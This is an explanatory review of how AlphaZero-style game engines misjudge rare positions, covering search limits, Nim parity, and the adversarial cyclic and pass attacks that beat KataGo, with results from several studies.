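Search hides these mistakes during play. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, found that AlphaZero's policy head no longer played optimally without search. In some positions the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

Grupen and colleagues call such contradictions "policy-value misalignment". They measure it by comparing the search's move probabilities with a second set derived from the value head. In the second set, each move's probability is proportional to exp(v), where v is the value head's estimate for the position after the move. The random-start version scored worse on this measure than ordinary AlphaZero, despite its accurate values. One reason may be that the second set spreads probability across the moves even when the values are perfectly accurate. With one winning move and four losing ones, it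 gives the winning move only 65%, so a search that correctly chose that move every time would still count as misaligned.

### A remedy tested on three games

The remedy that Grupen and colleagues propose, VISA-VIS, changes AlphaZero's training in two ways:

- **Move choice:** The engine sometimes picks its training moves from the value-based probabilities instead of the search probabilities.
- **Symmetric copies:** For each position it visits, the engine generates rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies. It stores the copy whose estimated value differs most from the original's, together with the correctly adjusted result.

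In tic-tac-toe, this reduced the average generalisation error from 1.44 to 0.64 and the share of positions with errors above 3 to 0.6%. Both changes add positions that ordinary self-play would miss. In the example with one winning move, the value-based rule selects a losing move about a third of the time, which leads the game into less familiar positions.

The other two games were tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board and Connect Four. Both have too many positions to check one by one, so the researchers looked for errors in endgames. They played 100,000 games of each, forcing the engine to choose the move with the lowest search probability, and collected every endgame position where the value error was above 1.

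| Game | Training games | Misjudged positions found | AlphaZero's average error | VISA-VIS's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 1.75 million | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 7.5 million | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

In 4×4 tic-tac-toe, three separately trained engines all misjudged these positions, so the errors weren't an accident of one training run.

These results are weaker evidence than those from ordinary tic-tac-toe. AlphaZero's average error had to be above 1, because the researchers kept only the positions it misjudged. This selection also gave VISA-VIS an advantage in the comparison, because nobody searched for positions it misjudged. The researchers also don't report how many endgame positions AlphaZero judged correctly, or how often training had visited the misjudged ones. Unlikely moves probably lead to rarely visited positions, but only the tic-tac-toe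 experiment measured the relationship directly.

### KataGo and Leela Chess Zero against exact solutions

Exact solutions also exist for some Go endgames in which safe stones divide the board into small, independent fights. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo on 22 composed puzzles of this kind. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also tested it on modified versions of the puzzles, positions reached by perfect play from some of them, and simplified versions of one puzzle. The table shows how often KataGo's stronger network chose an optimal move.

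| Test set | Positions | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have several winning moves. When KataGo played the winning side of positions from the third set against the exact solver, using 500 visits per move, it won 90.8% of the games.

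The stronger network's success rate rose and then fell as the researchers raised the search limit from 100 to 102,400 visits. In one puzzle, KataGo's estimated winning chance stayed below 40% for every move, although one of them wins by force. In another, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched further. Its estimates in that puzzle were high for both winning and losing moves, so they didn't show which moves won.

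These two cases show value errors, but the study's main results concern which moves KataGo chooses. Husna and Müller leave a systematic comparison of KataGo's estimates with the true results for future work. They also do not measure how rare such positions are in KataGo's training games. Rarity may contribute to the mistakes, but the puzzles are also difficult because the result depends on tiny differences between many small fights. KataGo did worst in long corridors where several moves had similar values.

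In chess, endgame tablebases give the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Husna and Müller describe an earlier study by Haque and colleagues that checked the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero, against these tables. More training and deeper search both greatly increased the number of optimal moves. But even with deep search, the strongest network was still far from mastering some five-piece endgames, and in a few cases a small search replaced the network's correct move with a wrong one. This study also measured whether the moves were optimal, not how accurate the values were.

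Individual failures also occur with more pieces. According to *Chess AI* (2021), Leela missed a forced checkmate in a composed puzzle after searching 60 million positions. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a real game in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network gave the correct first move a winning chance of only 63.5%, and a search of more than a million positions did not find the win. These examples show that large errors exist, but not how common they are or whether missing data caused them.

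### Nim, where the rule itself is hard to learn

Zhou and Riis mainly studied Nim, where missing data are not the main problem. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap in a row of heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The winner depends on the number of ones in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play, and otherwise that player can win. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by reducing the heap of 3 to 1, which makes all the columns even.

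Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style engine on this game. It learned to play well on small boards, but on larger ones its value head did no better than guessing and its policy head gave the search no useful guidance. Changing the training settings hardly helped. They report that the engine could handle fewer than 10 heaps, although they would have expected 50 or more.

They attribute this to parity, whether a count is odd or even, which is notoriously difficult for neural networks to learn. Changing one heap by a single counter can reverse the winner, so a similar position in the training data is a poor guide to a new one. If one heap is hidden, the others give no information about who is winning, whereas a partly covered Go board usually still gives some.

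Self-play then makes the problem worse, because a value head whose outputs are little better than guesses leads to many wrong game results. Zhou and Riis found earlier that even a modest share of wrong labels could reduce a network's accuracy on parity to chance.

They distinguish between a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an "expert", which finds the best move in any legal position. Suppose a game starts with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. A champion only has to learn to take the whole heap of 2. The next 100 moves are forced and the opponent goes first, so the champion takes the last counter. An expert must also know what to do with a heap of 2 and any number of single counters, which depends on whether that number is odd or even. The tic-tac-toe engine was a champion when it used search, but its value head was far from an expert.

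In tic-tac-toe, the same kind of network learned the correct values once it was trained on the missing positions. In Nim, however, more training positions help mainly if they include the exact position the engine will face, unless the network also learns the rule.

Zhou and Riis argue that parity causes trouble in chess too, but one of their examples gives only partial support. They composed a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy head gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, but its value head correctly rated the winning move at 90.3%, and the search corrected the mistake almost at once.

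### Starting self-play from other positions

Starting training games from random legal positions isn't practical in larger games, so some methods start them from positions the engine has already visited. Go-Exploit is one such method, and the modified versions of AlphaZero that Trudeau and Bowling tested on 9×9 Go are variants of it. It stores positions from either self-play games or the search.

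Trudeau and Bowling also tested Go-Exploit on Connect Four, where its four variants won 59% to 64% of their games against AlphaZero by the end of training. In both games, Go-Exploit visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero overall, especially late in the game. The number of new Connect Four positions AlphaZero visited dropped abruptly after move 10, when it stopped choosing moves at random.

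The study measured the accuracy of the values on positions that occurred in games from the normal start and on positions that the engine had only considered in its search. The second kind is more relevant here because many of these positions never occur in a game.

| Positions | AlphaZero's error | Go-Exploit's error |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, played | 0.196 | 0.151 to 0.170 |
| Connect Four, searched | 0.161 | 0.108 to 0.136 |
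| 9×9 Go, played | 0.293 | 0.214 to 0.241 |
| 9×9 Go, searched | 0.244 | 0.165 to 0.179 |

In 9×9 Go, the error fell by 27% to 32% on searched positions and by 18% to 27% on played ones. This modest difference fits the idea that wider coverage helps most away from the usual lines of play. For Connect Four, Trudeau and Bowling compared the values with the results of each engine's own games, although the game is solved and they could have used exact values.

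They also tested AlphaZero with the methods KataGo uses to vary its starting positions. In Connect Four, these methods helped slightly, but much less than Go-Exploit did.

Go-Exploit picks its starting positions at random from its archive, including many that the engine already understands. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, instead select positions where the engine's evaluation proved wrong. They define the regret of a position as the average squared difference between the search's value for each chosen move and the final result, from that position to the end of the game. If the values for the last four moves were 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and −1 and the player lost, the regret at the first of these moves would be

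(1.9² + 1.8² + 0.5² + 0²) / 4 ≈ 1.8

An additional output of the network learns to rank positions by regret, so the method can also select positions that appeared only in the search. A small buffer holds the selected positions, and about half of the new games start from one of them. The choice favours high regret, so a position with a regret of 1 is about nine times as likely to be chosen as one with a regret of 0.8.

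Tsai and colleagues compared this method with AlphaZero and Go-Exploit on three games. On the Elo rating scale, a lead of 77 points means an expected score of about 61%.

| Game | Elo gain over AlphaZero | Elo gain over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 |

Go-Exploit finished below AlphaZero in Go and Hex by these ratings, but the ratings came only from games against an earlier AlphaZero network. Against independent programs, Go-Exploit did better than AlphaZero in all three games, and the regret-guided method did best. The ranking of the two older methods is therefore uncertain.

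The new method also improved an already strong 9×9 Go engine, raising its win rate against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks from 69.3% to 78.2%. The same amount of further training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit produced no meaningful change.

These results all measure playing strength, and the evidence about values is less direct. In 9×9 Go, the average regret of positions in the buffer fell from 0.655 when they entered it to 0.296 when they left. Some of this fall would probably have occurred without any learning, because the method selects positions after unusually bad predictions, and the next game from the same position is likely to end closer to the prediction. Regret also compares the search's values with game results, not the value head's estimates with perfect play. Tsai and colleagues compared learned values with exact values only in a toy problem, a tree of choices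 with five or six levels.

A more convincing example comes from a 9×9 Go position that White could win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which neither player can capture the other's stones. As training repeatedly returned to this position, White's win rate rose from 47% to over 90%. In another position with the same structure, it rose from 47% to 85%, so the engine had apparently learned something about the shape and not just memorised one board.

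### From small games to full-size Go

The tic-tac-toe result shows that a program can play perfectly from the normal start and still have inaccurate values for some positions. The size of its errors doesn't indicate the size of KataGo's, because KataGo has a far larger network and has trained on far more games. KataGo may generalise better to unfamiliar positions, but Go also has far more of them.

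Visit counts are much less informative in Go because nearly every position after the opening is new. A study of Go would have to count visits to similar positions instead. When a position contains a large ring-shaped group, the ring may matter more than the rest of the board in judging which positions are similar.

Random starting positions would not settle the question either. They cover every position in tic-tac-toe, but randomly placed Go stones would seldom form the kind of group that a cyclic attack creates. Play error would also remain wherever a capture requires a long sequence of moves that neither side finds in self-play.

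## How search and an adversary select positions with value errors

Tree search can correct a wrong value estimate by examining the positions that follow, as it did for the tic-tac-toe engine. But it also gives most of its visits to moves with high estimates, so positions the value head overrates get extra visits.

### The selection rule and the averages

Each visit starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, called a leaf. The value head evaluates the leaf, and the search includes this estimate in the average for every position along the path. If the game ends at the leaf, the search uses the actual result instead.

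Wang and colleagues give the rule that engines of this kind use to choose the path. At the engine's own turns, the visit follows the move m with the highest value of

V̄(m) + α · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m))

V̄(m) is the average of all estimates so far for the position after m and the positions below it. P(m) is the policy head's probability for m, n(m) is the number of times the search has visited m, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The first term favours moves with high average estimates, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but few visits. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

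On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and follows the move with the lowest result, because the opponent wants the engine's chances to be low. When the visits run out, the engine chooses a move based on how many visits each move received.

### A tree in which search corrects the error

Suppose the engine can play A or B, the policy head gives each a probability of 0.5, and α = 1. The value head correctly estimates the engine's chance of winning after B at 0.6. It estimates 0.9 after A, but the opponent has a refutation. The policy head gives the refutation a probability of 0.3 and a harmless reply 0.7. The value head correctly estimates the engine's chance at 0.1 after the refutation and 0.9 after the harmless reply, and these estimates stay the same further down each line. To keep the example simple, an unvisited reply starts with the average value of the position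 above it.

If the search begins by visiting A and B once each, the rule produces these numbers:

| Total visits | Visits to A | Visits to B | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 7 | 13 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Because of the overestimate, the search spends three of its first four visits on A, and an engine that stopped there would play A. The fifth visit reaches the refutation. From then on, the rule for the opponent's turns always selects the refutation, so every visit to A returns 0.1. After 20 visits, B is clearly ahead.

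The average for A is still 0.44, well above the true value of 0.1, because it includes the estimates from before the search found the refutation. *Measurable Monte Carlo Search Error Bounds* (2021) describes the single-agent version of this effect, in which results from early exploration make the search underestimate what the agent can achieve. A common correction is to replace the average with the best value once the search is over. Here, that is the value after the opponent's best reply, 0.1.

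### When every continuation shares the error

If the refutation only begins a long capture, and the value head keeps estimating 0.9 until the capture is almost complete, then every position the search reaches after A is estimated at 0.9. By the same rule, A gets 16 of the 20 visits and its average stays at 0.9. The extra visits make the estimate look better supported, even though none of them gets far enough into the capture for the value head to change its estimate.

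A larger search may not do much better. If the capture needs four exact moves by the opponent, and the search gives each of them a tenth of the visits at that point, only one visit in 10,000 follows the whole sequence, too few to change the average for A much. The search must first concentrate its visits on the capture near the end of the line, which lowers the average one move earlier, and then repeat this at each earlier move.

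*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) shows that looking H steps ahead leaves an error of at most γᴴ times the largest error in the value function, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, looking 100 steps ahead reduces the bound to 37% of that largest error. In Go γ is 1, so the bound does not shrink with depth, and the search improves on the value head only where it reaches finished games or positions that the value head judges more accurately.

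Averaging can also hide the difference between a good move and a bad one. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied artificial games in which they could set how often a wrong move loses. Suppose every position has two moves and any wrong move loses. Even if the program knows the true value of every position, an even average over later positions becomes less and less informative:

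| Moves after the choice | Winning positions after the right move | Winning positions after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 69% | 66% |

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that in such games a larger search can lead to worse decisions. The proof applies only to searches that spread their visits almost evenly, because it requires an extreme exploration constant, at least 330 for a search of 100 positions. They also found the effect in experiments on a range of these games. They cite earlier studies in which tree search that relies on averaging tended to misjudge even "shallow traps", positions in games like chess that the opponent can win by a short forced sequence.

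### Selection by the agent and selection by the opponent

In offline learning, an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value favours actions it overestimates, which causes overestimation bias. A game engine's search does the same when it compares its own moves. An opponent can add a second kind of selection by looking for positions in which the engine overrates its chances and steering the game towards them.

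The opponent controls only half the moves, so it needs the victim's moves to lead to the misjudged position too. They often do, because the victim's value function rates the position as good for the victim. If both players had correct values, they could not both improve their chances by entering the same position. If one player's value is wrong, both may choose moves that lead there.

A misjudged position is therefore not enough for an attack. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black can always win by connecting a few groups. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. But the position looks nothing like those in real games, and a victim might never let it arise.

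During training, the adversary developed a trap that worked against strong versions of KataGo playing without search but became less effective against a weak early version. The team's Go expert suspected that the early version escaped by accident, because it made many unnecessary defensive moves and some of them saved its stones. The stronger versions more often left a large group undefended when they were far ahead.

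The opponent's selection also makes average accuracy a poor guide. Suppose the value head misjudges one position in a million, and a game has 150 positions. Ordinary play then meets an error in about

150 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 6,700 games

Even if the engine lost every game with such an error, its win rate would fall by only 0.015 percentage points, far too little to notice in a normal match. But an opponent who can steer the game to such a position triggers the error every time.

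This calculation assumes that the misjudged positions are scattered independently, but a misjudged group can stay on the board for many moves. If each error lasted for 50 positions, only about one ordinary game in 333,000 would contain one. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games, so errors this rare would still have appeared in about 170 of those games. Positions can therefore be very rare in the training data without being absent.

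### Training an adversary

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary much as KataGo was trained, but its opponent was a copy of KataGo, the victim, whose network never changed. The adversary could query the victim's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned only from positions where the adversary was to move, because the aim was to exploit the victim, not to imitate it.

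The adversary's search also had to change, because an ordinary search picks the replies it rates best for the opponent and would therefore miss the victim's mistakes. Suppose a trap wins unless the victim finds one saving move, and the victim's policy head gives that move a probability of 2%. An ordinary search will eventually find the saving move and value the trap at close to 0. The adversary's search draws the victim's replies from the victim's policy head, so it values the trap at about 0.98.

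This is an exact model of a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of its turns in the tree. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so the researchers used it mainly for comparisons.

The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full-strength victim. It could still learn something from lost games through KataGo's auxiliary targets. The researchers also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult opponents:

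1. The adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo without search.
2. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version, until it reached the strongest network available.
3. The victim then began to search, with its visits rising in steps from 2 to 131,072. From this stage on, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

According to Gleave and colleagues, the adversary won more than 95% of its games against KataGo playing without search after 200 million training steps. It needed another 300 million to beat KataGo reliably at 4,096 visits. After that, it needed little extra data for each stronger victim, although each game took more compute because the victim searched more.

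Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but fewer than 2% as many games. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. They then added a rule that prevented such passes and trained a second adversary against the protected version. The second adversary won by capturing a ring-shaped group.

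At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method, approximate best response, to estimate an opponent's exploitability (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2022). It also trains an AlphaZero-style agent whose search uses the opponent's policy, with a curriculum that increases the opponent's search. Against a copy of AlphaZero, the trained agent won 90% of Go games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits plays like a strong professional and may be superhuman.

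### Win rates as the victim searches more

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below. "Protected" means that the victim had the rule against early passing.

| Victim's visits per move | Victim | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Protected | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Protected | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unprotected | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unprotected | 50 | 82% |
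| 10 million | Unprotected | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helped the victim, but even 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, did not stop the attack. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%, so these matches alone don't show that ten times more search helped. The victim also ran 1,024 search threads at 10 million visits, compared with 10 at 1 million, and more threads tend to weaken play for a given number of visits.

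Search was much more effective against the first adversary. That adversary won almost every game when KataGo didn't search, but only 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. Modelling KataGo's search exactly raised this to 88%, but at 16 visits the win rate fell to 8% even with the exact model. This is probably because a mistaken pass loses as soon as the adversary also passes, so even a very short search can reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the result.

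The win rates don't measure how much search improved the victim's judgment, because a victim that searches more may just enter dangerous positions less often. It also behaves less like the adversary's model of it, so the adversary makes more mistakes.

The adversary lost 9 of 50 games against a victim with 1 million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position but then let the victim escape. The researchers returned to those five positions and had the adversary model the victim's search as well as its policy. It then found a winning move in all five, though it needed between 10 and 100,000 simulated victim visits to do so. A better model of the victim might therefore have raised the adversary's win rate against strong search.

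### How search changes the victim's judgment

To examine KataGo's judgment separately, Wang and colleagues looked at games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In ten of these games, the team's Go expert identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits in each position and checked whether it ranked a winning move first. They repeated the test on six positions where the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake.

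| Visits | Correct in the ten positions | Correct in the six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The first row has zeros because the researchers chose positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 visits. The improvement in later rows suggests that search corrects many of these errors, but even a trap three moves deep could require hundreds of thousands of visits. KataGo solved the last of the six only at 2.5 million.

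The adversary responded to stronger search by choosing traps that were harder to see. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of its wins against victims with little search to 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against a victim with 10 million visits. The average number of moves between the victim's last chance to escape and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4 (p = 0.014). Part of this increase could be a selection effect, because a victim with strong search would have escaped the shorter traps, and those games would not be among the adversary's wins. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect must be limited, since the adversary won most of its games.

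Finally, they took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move and gave it 1 billion visits in each. It still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times the search used in typical computer tournaments, so no practical amount of search would correct the errors in these positions.

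## What KataGo misjudges when an adversary attacks it

In a cyclic attack, the adversary captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. Following one takes only a few rules of Go.

### Liberties, capture and living groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to it are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

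A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, however well they play. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but can't, because a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A surrounded group without two eyes is dead unless it can make them, break out or capture some of the stones around it. Dead stones often stay on the board long after they die, because neither player needs to play there.

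### A cyclic attack from the first stones to the capture

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, analyzed one game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

White's opening moves were poor, and KataGo estimated its winning chance at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quadrant, and the group looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edges, which left KataGo in control of the centre. Pelrine suspected this helped White later, because KataGo could ignore many moves in an area where it was already strong.

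From move 74, White built a trap around its apparently dead stones. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, which formed a closed ring around White's small group. Simple moves could have saved the ring until White played move 189. After that nothing could, and KataGo's huge lead was gone. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance to recover.

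When KataGo escaped, it may not have detected the danger. In each of ten games that the adversary lost, KataGo's stones had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it played the wrong move. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected the ring to another group, but those moves were also consistent with routine play by a side that is far ahead and finishing the game.

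After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating a KataGo that played without search by capturing large groups with few liberties, most of which weren't rings. These attacks almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps, the adversary had mostly switched to rings, and it later learned to win even when KataGo used search. KataGo's network therefore misjudges some other large groups too, but the ring attack was the one that still worked against deeper search. The finished adversary won only on boards of at least 12×12, the sizes on which it built rings.

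### KataGo's estimates during the attack

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the ring was captured. They also measured its prediction loss, which is high when KataGo gives the actual result a low probability. In games that the adversary won, this loss was well above its level in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The two findings are compatible, probably because play often continues long after the capture.

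Some of the estimates also fluctuated sharply before settling. In one randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning repeatedly rose and fell between moves 248 and 272, during a fight in which the players kept recapturing single stones.

The adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme. Its network follows KataGo's design but learned from games in which rings were common, so a network of this kind can learn to predict how such games end. Skill at Go can't explain the difference, because the adversary ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

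The adversary's evaluation of rings may still be wrong. All of its training games were against KataGo, so it could have learned to rate a position highly because KataGo would fail to save the ring, even if a competent opponent would save it.

### Positions that differ by one stone

To test whether the ring itself caused the misjudgment, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair had a complete ring, and in the other they broke the ring by swapping the colours of one or two stones or by moving a stone one intersection. These changes affected the score by at most one point and left the best moves and the status of every group the same. In a hand-built pair and a pair from a real game, many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two positions very differently.

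The researchers then looked at the activations, the numbers the network computes internally. Each of its roughly 40 layers has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the complete and the broken ring, while earlier layers had no comparable difference. The same channels also differed in a third pair, though less strongly, perhaps because the ring there was alive. In a control pair, where the ring was broken in both positions, a similar change of one stone had no such effect.

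Wang and colleagues did not alter these channels to see whether the estimate would change, so the evidence is only correlational. The error may also arise before layer 26. When the researchers compared the network with a version trained on rings, the same channels differed, but clear differences had already appeared between layers 16 and 22.

Wu describes a similar test in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online article about the attack. He edited many misjudged positions so that the ring no longer connected to itself but still enclosed the group inside it, and the misjudgment disappeared. It also made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside it. The surrounded group therefore doesn't cause the misjudgment.

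Researchers still can't fully explain why the attack works. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of the engine Leela Zero, left open how the network counts liberties and whether this explains the attack. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have resolved this for Go.

The closest recent work, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), examines chess puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela Chess Zero's policy network find the solution but the final output ranks another move higher. Steering the network away from learned safety concepts restored the solution in most of these puzzles. KataGo's network might similarly detect the danger to a ring and then override that detection, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

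### The same weakness in other engines

Wang and colleagues also ran their adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman engines. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and 5 of 142 games (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The wins are too few to show which engine is more vulnerable. The adversary loses to novices, but the team calculated in the online discussion that a player who won 3.5% of games against the human world No. 1 would rank among the top 250.

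Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third engine, MiniGo, on ring positions by hand and found that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He attributes the adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo mainly to its lack of training against them. The adversary predicted their moves with KataGo's network, so its predictions were often wrong, but its wins still came from capturing rings.

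Humans can also carry out the attack. Pelrine learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against an independently run KataGo bot, then the strongest on the KGS server.

Pelrine even beat this bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap, so the bot started with nine stones on the board. As a rough comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He said he wasn't confident of doing so consistently.

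The champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that humans can beat the top engines by playing chaotic, seemingly stupid moves, even after giving them nine stones, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026). This sounds like the cyclic attack, but the report doesn't name it or document any games, so it is weak evidence about current engines.

The transfer results make it unlikely that the weakness is an accident of one training run. They don't identify the cause, because all four engines both learned from self-play and used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points on the board. According to the research project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an engine built on a transformer was also vulnerable, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

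### The pass attack

The team's first adversary exploited a different mistake. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board and placed a few weak stones there. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player, so the weak stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting. KataGo had trained on these rules, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style play.

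In a sample of 250 games played without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and it won the other three by not passing. After its last move in each game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was about to lose by 86.

Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo was so wrong because these games were very unlike its self-play games. The adversary's network, which had trained on such games, predicted a win 98.6% of the time, close to the true rate of 98.8%. But this error differs in kind from KataGo's misjudgment of a doomed ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* points out that KataGo could easily have captured most of the stray stones and won. The decisive mistake was the pass, since the high estimate would have been right for a player who went on to capture those stones.

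Even a short search exposes a mistaken pass, and by 32 visits per move the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo. The rule against early passing also stopped the attack, and KataGo won all 1,600 test games. A ring can be doomed many moves before it is captured, and there is no equally simple rule for when an engine should defend one.

### Four explanations for the misjudged rings

There are four main candidate explanations for the misjudgment, and they make different predictions:

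| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training games lacked such positions | Adding enough ring positions corrects the estimate |
| The network learned a local rule that fails on rings | It overrates the safety of large rings, but not of similar groups that don't form a loop |
| Self-play results were wrong | When KataGo plays both sides, doomed rings usually survive |
| The capture lies beyond the search horizon | Equally long captures of other groups cause similar errors, and enough search corrects them |

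Wu estimates that large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting rings that are already safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. But 0.1% of KataGo's training games would still be about 57,000.

Other rare shapes seem to cause similar errors. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a network that gave inaccurate values, including one of 0.99, in a problem where a player sacrifices several stones and then captures in return. The study suggests that the training data contained too few examples of this pattern, but doesn't test this. Rarity could explain why training left such errors uncorrected, but not why several engines all overrate the safety of rings.

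Wu's proposal explains the direction of the error. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network needs many layers to combine information about a large group. Wu suggests that the network in effect passes a running total of liberties from stone to stone along the group. If the group has ends, the total stops growing once it has covered every stone, but in a ring it can keep going round and count the same liberties again.

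Suppose a ring of 16 stones has 6 liberties, and the liberty total moves one stone per layer in one direction. After 16 layers the total is correct at 6, but it rises to 12 after 32 layers and 18 after 48. The same mistake could affect eyes. Writing on a Go forum as lightvector, Wu describes a rule under which a group counts as alive if the count reaches two eyes or many liberties. If a ring has only one eye and it is counted twice, the rule would classify a group that may be dead as permanently safe.

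A correct rule would have to keep track of which points it had already counted. That takes more of the network's capacity, and Wu estimates that the simpler rule works in more than 99.9% of natural games. Even large rings often survive for other reasons, so the faulty rule still predicts the right result. As with the two features in the earlier example that always agreed in training, training on ordinary games does little to favor the correct rule. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

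The online article objects that this explanation is incomplete, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replies that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo's success with them supports his explanation. A stronger objection is that KataGo's input already includes liberty counts from separate code, which its developers added after earlier mistakes with large groups. This makes a simple miscount of liberties less likely, though the network could still miscount eyes or use the supplied counts badly. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, but he had no direct evidence of the rule inside the network.

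If KataGo misses the capture for both sides in self-play, the recorded results contain the play error described earlier. Researchers can test this by having KataGo play both sides from positions where an expert has established that the ring is lost. If the attacker usually wins, wrong self-play results can't be the main problem.

A capture beyond the search horizon can explain why search fails to correct a wrong estimate, but not why the estimate was wrong. Even without search, the network gives very different values to the complete and broken rings, although the stones' liberties and the best moves are the same in both.

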